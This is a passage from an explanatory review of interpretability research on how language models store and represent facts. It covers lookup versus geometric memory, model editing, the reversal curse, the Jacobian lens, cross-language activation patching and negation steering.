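The same clustering appeared in models trained only on single links, so it doesn't depend on the path-finding exercises. The models also had enough room for a lookup table. When wide networks were trained on tiny graphs with their vectors frozen, they formed a lookup table after two steps. When the vectors could change, the networks could have learned either a table or a geometry. They learned the geometry, although it took about 100 steps and is no more compact than the table for graphs like these. The researchers attribute the shape of the geometry to gradient descent's tendency to favour the leading eigenvectors, but they can't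 explain why deeper networks learn a geometry instead of a lookup table.

Training doesn't always produce a geometry. One small network with larger random starting vectors and a low learning rate learned a purely associative memory. On the large path-star graphs, the models also had to be trained on every link in both directions. A transformer trained only on links pointing away from the centre did poorly at finding paths in either direction. Models trained on smaller graphs formed a geometry without the reversed links, so it's unclear whether leaving them out damages the geometry itself or only the model's ability to use it.

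This experiment is far removed from language. The graphs are symbolic, every node is a single token, and all the links express the same relation. The main transformer had only 12 layers and had never seen ordinary text. In a harder graph whose paths kept branching, accuracy was above chance but fell when the test paths had nothing in common with the training paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also accept that lookup is enough to explain how models handle unconnected facts, and consider the geometric view necessary only where facts depend on one another. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of Italy" are separate links that don't form a longer path for the positions to reveal.

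### Evidence for lookup in real models

The lookup account of language models is older. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that an MLP (also called a feed-forward layer) has almost the same form as a memory of keys and values. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the input. Each key kᵢ is a vector that the layer compares with x, and f turns the strength of the match into a weight for the corresponding value vᵢ. The paper conjectured that keys detect patterns in the preceding text and that values represent the tokens likely to come next. For example, a key that matches "the capital of France" might have a value that favours "Paris". This reading is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the MLP in the same way, and notes that it typically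 has four times as many keys as the hidden state has dimensions.

The formula describes every MLP of this design, whatever the MLP has learned, so it alone is not evidence that models look facts up. That evidence has to come from experiments on particular facts. The best known are those of Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022). *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) credits these experiments with identifying the middle-layer MLPs as the main store of associations between subjects and their attributes. Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They disrupted the model's representation of a subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored hidden states one at a time to find which ones brought the answer back.

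Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats a matrix in one of these MLPs as a lookup table and overwrites an entry. Suppose the matrix W turns the key k for "Eiffel Tower" into a value that leads to "Paris", and an editor wants the value v* instead, which leads to "Rome". In simplified form, the edit is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*, and multiplying it by any key perpendicular to k gives the same result as before the edit. Real keys overlap, so edits have side effects, and these can be used to test how a model stores its facts. Many researchers took the success of such edits as evidence that the facts are in those matrices.

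If edits work by changing the weights where a fact is stored, they should be most effective in the layer where causal tracing locates the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that they aren't. Edits also succeeded in other layers, and for replacing an old fact with a new one, the tracing results didn't help identify which MLP layer to edit. For one variant of the task, tracing had some relation to success, but knowing which layer was edited was a far better predictor. A successful edit therefore shows that changing some weights can override an answer, not that those weights stored the original fact. Causal tracing doesn't show where the fact is stored either. It finds hidden states that carry information towards the answer, but that information may have entered the model's processing somewhere else.

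### Facts inside an entity's vector

Ravfogel and colleagues describe a kind of geometric memory that is easy to mistake for lookup. In their account, an entity's vector contains every fact the model can recall about it, and the MLP only selects the relevant one. A person's vector might have one block of numbers for place of birth and another for occupation. They prove that for N subjects and R relations, the number of dimensions need only grow in proportion to R log N. Each doubling of the number of subjects therefore adds the same number of dimensions.

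To see whether training finds such a solution, they gave a one-layer transformer 4,096 invented subjects and up to 16 relations, and assigned the answers at random so that the model had to memorise each one. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough when training could change the subjects' vectors, but the model needed 512 when those vectors were frozen at random values. One linear map per relation recovered almost every answer from the trained vectors, even though the answers were mixed together in the same dimensions.

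In the most telling experiment, the researchers replaced all the facts with new random answers, rewrote the subjects' vectors to contain these answers, and left the MLP unchanged. Without further training, the model got a substantial share of the new facts right. Its MLP had learned how to select an answer, but not which answer goes with which subject. Yet this MLP fits the key-value formula as well as any other, so nobody can tell from a layer's form whether it contains facts.

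The models' mistakes did differ between the two kinds of memory. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave the model too few dimensions, most of its errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, such as naming a person's occupation instead of their place of birth. In one comparison between models of similar accuracy, these made up 84% of the errors with trained vectors and 39% with frozen ones. They leave the same measurement on a large pretrained model for future work.

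### The reversal curse

A model that stores "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" as the nearness of two vectors should recall the director from the title as easily as the title from the director. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Barrington is one of the fictitious celebrities used in that paper, so the model could not have seen the facts before. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the fine-tuned model was given a description that had always followed the name in training, the correct name was no more likely than random words.

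A lookup table with one-way entries would produce this result. If W contains the term that leads from Barrington to her description but not the reverse term, the first query scores 1 and the second scores 0. The model has stored the fact in the order the text stated it, so the memory includes part of the wording.

The main cause appears to be the training objective. When a model is trained to predict the next token, a sentence that starts with Barrington's name never trains it to produce the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which is also trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama 0%. A fine-tuning method designed to remove this difference in training improved Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

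In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, by which a few items are very common and most are rare. A rare fact may never appear in both orders. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the word order within names and other chosen phrases, and this greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

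These remedies could work by giving the model a single representation of the fact, which it can enter from either side, or by adding a second entry to the table. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried to determine which. They compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that use information from both directions. A masked language model fills in blanks using the text on either side. Masked fine-tuning adapts an ordinary model by showing it a sentence with blanks followed by the complete sentence. Most training facts appeared in both orders, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one:

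| Test facts | Next-token training | Masked language model | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple synthetic facts | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

When Coda-Forno and colleagues changed the training so that the model never had to predict the entity at the start of the fact, such as Barrington's name, accuracy in all three rows dropped to 0%. The model apparently has to be trained to produce that entity, as one would expect if the reversed fact is a separate entry.

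They also compared hidden states inside the MLPs and found that a fact and its reverse were far apart. One consistent offset could still lead from every fact to its reverse, so they trained a linear probe to recognise the difference between the two. After masked fine-tuning, the probe couldn't distinguish this difference from the one between two unrelated facts. In the masked language model, it mostly couldn't distinguish it from the difference between two facts about the same subject. The paper is inconsistent about which method groups facts by subject more strongly, so these details are less certain than the main result. A nonlinear connection is still possible, and the largest model tested had 4 billion weights.

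The reversal curse is strong evidence against the simplest geometric memory, in which each entity has a single vector. It doesn't rule out every geometry, because some models use different vectors for reading a token and for predicting it. In those models, the score from A to B can differ from the score from B to A without a lookup table. To avoid the curse in their largest graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to include reversed links, which ordinary text doesn't reliably contain.

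Order of mention also matters for facts that the model reads from its prompt rather than recalling from its weights. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". Switching from a question about the first fact to one about the second moved the hidden state in nearly the same direction, whatever the names were. Zhou averaged this movement over many lists and added it to the hidden state for a question about a new list of four facts. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model then answered from the fact at the intended position in 84% of cases, a Gemma model in 54% and a Llama model in 36%. Random vectors of equal length almost never had this effect. This geometry encodes a fact's place in the list, such as "second", and the model must still look up what that fact says.

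### How much could be geometric

Very few facts about named entities can be stored as positions, because most of these entities have no vector of their own in the token table. "Miles Davis" is at least two tokens, which the early layers have to combine. If the resulting vector encodes his instrument, weights in those layers must have added that information, most naturally through some form of lookup.

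The hidden states that result can still be highly geometric. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for facts in the hidden states of five pretrained models, taken at the last token of the entity's name. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to predict the output vector of the answer's first token. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right token comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. For facts about people, the average was 0.44 using the token table and 0.69 at the best layer. The best layers were usually between half and four-fifths of the way through the model. (Some of the 0.44 may come from common answers, or from a surname that hints at a nationality.)

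On a set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, restricted to those the models knew, the probes ranked the right token first 53–55% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14–18% of the time. So the probes can read roughly half of these facts from the subject's position in a middle layer, and a nonlinear probe might find more. But this doesn't show how many of the facts the model stores geometrically, because earlier layers may have looked them up and written them into the hidden state. Causal experiments settled this question in the one-layer model, but no one has yet done the equivalent in the pretrained ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it's unclear even in principle how to separate the two kinds of storage in a deep network.

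Facts are most plausibly stored as positions when they belong to a larger arrangement, such as where cities lie or which animals belong to which group. A model can then use one position to answer many questions, including some that no training text answered directly. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that the internal arrangements of quite different domains correspond in several models, so that simple mappings lead from one to another. If the arrangement of countries matched that of their capitals, a model could find a capital partly by position. But the match would have to be precise enough to separate Paris from the other candidates, and the weakness of geometric memory is that its retrieval is approximate.

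Storing facts as positions is least plausible for chains of unrelated facts. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one pass, a model with a geometric memory needs x's vector to contain the answer already. With R relations and chains of k steps, there are R^k such answers for each person, so 10 relations and three steps would require 1,000. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model without room for these has to hold more facts in its attention and MLP weights instead. The model can avoid both requirements by writing out the intermediate answer. Once it has written the wife's name, it can fetch her vector from the token table and find her mother in one step. The model can then use what it knows only by first producing a word, which fits poorly with the hypothesis that language merely expresses what the geometry already contains.

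## What "separable from surface form" can mean

Researchers who call a model's knowledge separable from surface form may mean invariance, decomposition, interchange or independence, and each needs its own test.

Invariance means that texts with the same content have the same vector. "Paris is the capital of France" and its French translation would produce identical hidden states, and "Paris is the capital of Italy" would produce a different one. (Without the condition about Italy, a model that gave every sentence the same vector would pass.)

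Decomposition allows the vector to record the wording too, as long as it is the sum of a content part and a form part. The English sentence about France shares its content part with the French translation and its form part with the English sentence about Italy. This leads to a prediction about a fourth sentence, "Paris est la capitale de l'Italie":

h(French, Italy) = h(French, France) + h(English, Italy) − h(English, France)

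The content part for France and the form part for English cancel out, which leaves Italian content in French form.

Interchange means that if the content is swapped while the form stays the same, the model's behavior follows the new content. Suppose a researcher takes the content part from a run on the English sentence about Italy and inserts it into a run on the French sentence about France. The model should continue in French, but as if it had read that Paris is the capital of Italy. Patching between prompts in different languages tests this most directly.

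Independence means that the model can use the content without any linguistic format. Suppose a model has to name the river that flows through the French capital after reading either true sentence, or through the Italian capital after reading the false one. Either way, it has to get from the country to Paris and from Paris to the Seine. For the content to be independent, the intermediate step must not depend on a representation of the word "Paris" in any language. The test is to remove everything word-like from the hidden states and check whether the model still answers "the Seine".

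Invariance implies decomposition, because the form part can be zero. Interchange also implies a decomposition, though not necessarily into a sum, and it further implies that later layers use the parts separately. Independence can't be ranked as stronger or weaker than these properties. A model that internally translated every text into English could be invariant and still do all its reasoning in a linguistic format. Another model could reason in a format unrelated to words but mix content and form so thoroughly that no sum separates them.

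The separation hypothesis does not require invariance, since its second claim requires only that the same content have the same place or the same relations to other places. But giving a stored geometry a new language interface requires at least interchange, and also independence if the stored content must be free of the old model's vocabulary.

### Different prompts have different hidden states

Strict invariance can't hold throughout a language model, because the model has to continue French text in French and so must keep track of the language. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the much stronger result that, with probability one, any two different prompts have different final hidden states at their last token. The English sentence about France therefore has a different vector from its translation, and even from the same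 sentence with a full stop added.

The theorem covers transformers that process text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Their components must be real-analytic, meaning they are smooth in a strong sense, as many common activation functions are. Training must start from weights drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and take a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

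To prove it, they take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. It isn't zero everywhere, because they can construct weights that give the two prompts different final states. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same state. A gradient-descent step can't move a set of weights that has volume into a set that has none, so the probability is still zero after training.

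Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The theorem also doesn't cover models whose weights are rounded to a few bits, although Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in the rounded models they tested. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same last-token state at any layer of any model tested.

They also recovered prompts from hidden states. Their algorithm needs the hidden state of every token at one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. On GPT-2 Small, an old model, it recovered every token of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The last token's state alone should be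 enough in principle, but they have no efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from it.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes, however, that a transformer isn't invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because attention and normalisation can turn different arbitrary vectors into the same result. It is invertible only for inputs that are sequences of real tokens.

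This rules out strict invariance but not decomposition. Suppose a model gave each sentence two numbers, one for content and one for language. The sentences about France would be (1, 0) in English and (1, 1) in French, and those about Italy would be (2, 0) and (2, 1). All four points are different, so anyone could recover the exact sentence from its point, but the first number still gives the content regardless of the language.

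The theorem also doesn't rule out approximate invariance, because it sets no minimum distance between the hidden states. If the language number were 0.000001 instead of 1, translations would almost coincide. The evidence against approximate invariance comes from measured distances. For example, Lin and colleagues found that translations in LLaMA-2-7B were on average only a little closer together than unrelated sentences.

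### Separating content from form within a vector

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tested decomposition in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. To isolate grammar, they averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items". The meanings differ, so they should largely cancel out. To isolate meaning, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed each average S from the vector X of an English sentence that had not contributed to it:

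X − (X · S / |S|²) S

The result is perpendicular to S, so no part of X that points along S remains.

Removing the meaning average made paraphrases less similar but had no significant effect on the similarity between sentences with the same grammar. Removing the grammar average had a stronger effect on meaning, perhaps because a grammatical pattern also restricts what a sentence can say. For example, every sentence with the pattern above contains a word such as "must" or "could". The researchers conclude that meaning and grammar are partly separable. Their results were qualitatively the same in two much smaller models.

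*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports a stronger separation in models of up to 1.5 billion weights, between a subspace for meaning and one for grammar. The meaning test was to find a sentence's paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. The grammar test was to find a sentence with the same template among 70 that were closer in meaning. Both tests succeeded at every layer. The paper notes that paraphrases often share many words, which makes the meaning test easier. The grammar result is more convincing because sentences with the same template had very few words in common.

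Neither experiment required fine distinctions in meaning. The vector of a sentence about rules could match the vector of its paraphrase just by encoding that the topic is rules. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy" have nearly the same topic, so a content part that encodes only the topic might not distinguish them.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that test both interchange and independence. The experiments use a method that finds the words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say.

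A change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t passes through the later layers to the final hidden states at position t and every later position t′. When the change is small, a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian) describes its effect, as in the relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues.

The derivatives for one prompt partly reflect what that prompt does with a concept. To find the model's general tendency, the researchers averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

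J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ estimates its average effect on the final hidden states. The model's own output step then converts this into a probability for each token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is a rescaling step, W_U is the matrix with one word vector per row, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens are the lens's description of the hidden state. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, a word in neither the prompt nor the answer.

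Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction at layer ℓ that corresponds to one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so unrestricted sums of these directions could probably produce any hidden state. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of points that a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, can produce with weights of zero or more. If the limit were one direction, the J-space would be a set of rays from the origin, one per token. If it were two, the J-space would also include the flat wedges between pairs of rays. The J-space part of a hidden state is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and this part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in hidden states.

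### Swapping one concept for another

To exchange two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each token's direction a hidden state contains and swap the amounts:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the directions for, say, "France" and "China", c contains the amount of each in h, and σ swaps the two amounts. If h contains three units of "France" and one of "China", h′ contains one of "France" and three of "China". The part of h perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

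After this swap, the model completed prompts about France's capital, language and continent with the answers for China. The same edit worked in differently worded prompts, as interchange requires, but it was unreliable. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the model ranked the expected answer first 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the edit's strength. The edit worked best for countries and worst for number words.

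One example separates content from language more clearly. Given a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" at intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped the representations of these words for those of "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The edit changed the content of the answer but not its language, as interchange requires. But the lens associates the edited representations with English words, which counts against independence.

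### Reasoning without the word-like part

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model could use concepts represented outside the J-space. For 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as the spider, they built a vector for the intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged hidden states over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The J-space part typically contained only 10–15% of this vector's variance, but swapping that part alone produced the expected answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed. The rest therefore affected the model's reasoning mainly by changing the small J-space part, which is associated with words.

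In a broader test, they removed the ten strongest token directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. In the most aggressive version, accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model still did about as well as before at judging grammar, finding answers in a given passage and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering many subjects.

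Recognising a fact among several options seems to survive when a model's J-space is disrupted, but producing it from memory often doesn't. On TriviaQA, whose questions have no answer options, a model with a disrupted J-space scored well below a smaller Claude model with its J-space intact. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, is therefore only partly right to list recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space.

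Some content influenced the output without passing through the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, it broke lines at about the right width although no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for a line's length, it answered 46, and swapping the numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same swap didn't change where it broke lines.

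The language of a passage and the length of a line are the clearest cases of information the model uses without its word-like representation, but both are facts about surface form. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that the model can use knowledge about the world this way. They are less specific, though, because the experiment removed only the ten strongest directions at each position and didn't track how the model reached any particular answer.

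### Word-like reasoning or a word-based tool

These results may mean that the model reasons in something close to words. The J-space part of a concept has much more influence than its size would suggest, and MLPs amplify the token directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this format may be convenient because the model can only act by producing tokens. They predict that a language model that can generate images could also develop a visual component.

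Alternatively, the lens may find only words because it can't detect anything else. It has one direction for each token and none for concepts without a single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the person interpreting the output has to connect them. The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't state that the spider has eight legs, as a proposition would. The readings are also mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, where the model might be using a format that the lens can't decode.

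The researchers have some evidence that their token directions only approximate the representations the model uses. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns recurring directions from hidden states without using the vocabulary. In some layers, the MLPs amplified the autoencoder's most J-space-like directions even more than the token directions. The model's representations may therefore be close to the token directions but not identical to them.

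A direction that makes the model more likely to say "spider" also doesn't necessarily represent the word "spider", because any concept of a spider that the model can talk about should have this effect, even if the concept is the same in every language. One way to tell would be to compare the directions for "spider" and its translations. If they nearly coincided, the direction would represent the concept rather than an English word. So far, the swaps support interchange, but independence is unproven for multi-step reasoning, where it matters most to the hypothesis.

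### Whether language and knowledge use separate mechanisms

A model might also process content and form with separate mechanisms. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. Making a verb agree with its subject takes formal competence, while knowing capital cities and reasoning about them takes functional competence. The human brain uses different mechanisms for the two, and the paper argues that models that use language as humans do may also need specialised mechanisms.

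Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for this division in five open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They compared five formal tasks with five functional ones, such as completing "France, whose capital," with "Paris". For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between components that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance. The other connections carried values from a different prompt, such as one about Italy, so they couldn't supply the right answer.

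The researchers compared circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number in either. Transfer measures how well the circuit for one task performs another, where 0 is no better than the altered prompt and 1 matches the full model. The medians were:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
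| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on direction |

The formal circuits overlapped only slightly more with one another than with functional circuits, so the models have no single grammar network. Circuits transferred better to tasks of their own kind, which gives some support for a division between formal and functional circuits, but all the medians were low. When the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed one group, and the capital task and its reverse formed another, separate from the remaining functional tasks.

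The boundary between language and knowledge is also debatable. Completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower" counts as a formal task because it tests the meaning of a word, but it also tests a fact about roses. The circuit for this task was large, and in the overlap analysis it resembled some functional circuits more than it resembled the other formal ones.

Hanna and colleagues found that every MLP belonged to every circuit. If facts are in the MLP weights, as the lookup account holds, they are in components the model also needs for grammar, so choosing which MLPs to keep couldn't separate knowledge from language. The circuits shared few individual neurons, though, so a division by neuron might still be possible.

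## Evidence from translation and rewording

Translation changes nearly all of a text's wording but keeps its content, so it is a natural test of the second claim. The strongest evidence that models separate content from wording comes from activation patching, where inserting hidden states from prompts in some languages changes what a model writes in another.

### Moving a concept between languages

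Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, illustrate the method with a skirt and a mill. A model gets five Estonian words with their French translations, followed by "seelik", the Estonian word for "skirt". It should continue with "jupe". The aim is to make it write "moulin", the French word for "mill", using hidden states from prompts that contain neither Estonian nor French:

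1. Ask the model to translate "molino" ("mill") from Spanish into English, again after five examples. Save the hidden states at the last token of "molino", from some chosen layer to the last one.
2. Do the same with another pair of languages, such as Polish and Russian.
3. Average the saved hidden states, layer by layer.
4. Run the Estonian–French prompt, but replace the hidden states at the last token of "seelik" with these averages.
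5. Let the model finish the translation.

In this single-word version of interchange, if the model writes "moulin", the averaged hidden states supplied the concept and the rest of the prompt supplied the language.

The method comes from *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024). Wendler and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied a model's output step to its intermediate hidden states and found that, during simple tasks in other languages, English words appeared there before words in the target language. This suggested a shared space of concepts, but they had only read the hidden states, so Dumas and colleagues changed them.

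In their first experiment, they gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts. One asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the other for "lemon" from French into Chinese. One layer at a time, they replaced the hidden state of the last token in the "lemon" prompt with the one from the "book" prompt. Patching at layers up to 11 had no effect, and the model wrote the Chinese word for "lemon". Patching at layers 12 to 16 produced "limone", Italian for "lemon", and patching at later layers produced "libro", Italian for "book". The model therefore determines the output language a few layers before the concept, and a patch between those points can change the language alone.

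However, the model could also have a separate translation mechanism for each pair of languages, working on vectors that mix concept and language inseparably. Averaging can tell these possibilities apart. If the hidden state for a concept C in language ℓ is a sum z_C + z_ℓ, the average over k languages is

z_C + (1/k)(z_ℓ₁ + … + z_ℓₖ)

so the concept survives and only the language is blurred. If the vectors are inseparable mixtures, an average over German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian should confuse every one of the mechanisms, and translation should get worse. It got better. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages didn't help, so the improvement came from mixing languages and not just from smoothing out noise. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in five other models, including one with 70 billion weights.

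They also inserted the averaged vectors into prompts that asked for a definition. According to an automatic similarity score, the definitions were about as good as those the model wrote when given the word itself, or slightly better. The averaged vector therefore contains enough information to describe a concept as well as translate it.

### When shared concepts appear

Körner and colleagues repeated the experiment at 26 points during the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-weight model trained mainly on European languages. They used 256 pairs of nouns with human translations, with English, Russian and Chinese as output languages, and counted an answer only if the whole word was right. For most pairs of languages, patching in the averaged concept worked at least as well as asking for the translation directly, even early in training. So the model doesn't seem to have built a separate set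 of concepts for each language and merged them later.

They also tested whether the shared space is really English. If it is, patching in hidden states from a prompt that only copies English words should work best. These states did have an early advantage when the output language was English. For Chinese and Russian outputs, they were no better than hidden states averaged over other languages, and sometimes worse.

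Languages with a larger share of the training data connected better to the shared space. English made up half of the data for most of training, Chinese 3–4% and Russian 2–3%. Patching improved translations into English the most and translations into Russian the least. The model mostly failed to translate Welsh and Swahili, which weren't in its data, but it could translate Cantonese, probably because Cantonese is similar to Mandarin. Patching also failed more often for rare words than for common ones.

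When native speakers checked the outputs, they found that the patch had often only changed which meaning of a word the model chose, so some of the apparent improvements were not better translations. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model sometimes wrote "avocado" without the patch, but with it wrote the expected answer, "attorney". Similarly, the patch changed the translation of "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow". The model also stopped copying the French word "tour" into English and wrote "tower". In such cases the averaging had removed an ambiguity that exists in only one of the languages. This may also account for part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found.

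Averaging over languages keeps what they have in common and discards the rest. If the average works as a patch, the languages share a component that the model can use, but any single French hidden state may still contain a lot that is specific to French. Both studies used only nouns, mostly ones with straightforward equivalents in other languages. Dumas and colleagues mention "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods, as the sort of concept they didn't test.

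### Negation in several languages

A noun can't be true or false, so these experiments provide little evidence about propositions. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) studied negation, which reverses what a sentence claims. Languages express negation differently. For example, French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, while Vietnamese puts a single particle before it.

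For each language, the researchers took 150 pairs of sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They used the average difference between the negative and positive sentences' hidden states as a steering direction. Then they had the model translate new sentences. Adding the direction to the hidden states of a sentence's tokens should negate the translation, and subtracting it should remove a negation. A trial counted as a success only if the translation was also in the right language and otherwise kept the original sentence's content.

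Six models with 1 to 12 billion weights were tested on English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences. The direction taken from English added a negation in 48–100% of cases and removed one in 77–99%, depending on the model and the language. In the three best models, the rates for the languages other than English were 93–100% for adding a negation and 88–99% for removing one. Random directions typically worked in 0% of cases. The directions taken from different languages had cosines between 0.48 and 0.82, so they were clearly related but not identical.

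The English direction also worked on languages not used earlier in the experiment. In the three models tested on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, it added a negation at least 85% of the time and removed one at least 88% of the time. On longer, more natural sentences, it still worked well in two of these models, but in Llama 3.1 8B it added a negation to only 58% of the Vietnamese sentences.

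The direction isn't tied to the word "not" either. In 44 cases, a model translated a Chinese negation with a word such as "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases. In one, being unwilling to participate in a discussion became wanting to participate.

This is probably the best evidence so far that models share something across languages that matters for truth. But it covers only explicit negation of a verb during translation, and most translations in the main tests were into English. Negation may also be an unusually favourable case. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work by several of the same researchers, in which most features found by sparse autoencoders did not have the same effect across languages, even though they were active in several. The direction encodes negation rather than truth, so adding it should turn "Paris is the capital of France"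 into a false sentence and "Paris is the capital of Italy" into a true one.

### Shared circuits

Patching shows that a hidden state from one language works in another, but not which intermediate steps the languages share. In 2025, Anthropic looked for those steps by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers traced how the model's features influenced one another. Features are recurring directions that often have a recognisable meaning. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages and led to a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

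The overlap was far from complete. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the full account on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, reports that 20 of the 27 features classed as multilingual were active for all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer strongly enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. A feature can therefore be active in several languages without strongly affecting the answer in all of them. Larger models seem to share a larger proportion of their features between languages, since the proportion was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

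*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports similar results for models trained on different proportions of English and other languages. The models used consistent internal circuits to answer equivalent questions in every language. A small set of features in the final layers determined the output language, and changing them changed the language of the answer.

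How many features two languages share also depends on how much text the model has processed. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared matching English and French paragraphs and found that the last sentences had more active features in common than the first. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences had fewer in common, so the increase isn't just a side effect of longer texts. They suggest that the model represents the meaning more fully as it processes more text, though they describe the work as preliminary. If they are right, tests on short, isolated sentences underestimate how much the languages share.

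### Truth probes on altered statements

All of this evidence concerns what a text means, rather than whether it is true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that a model's hidden states separate true statements from false ones less well when the wording changes.

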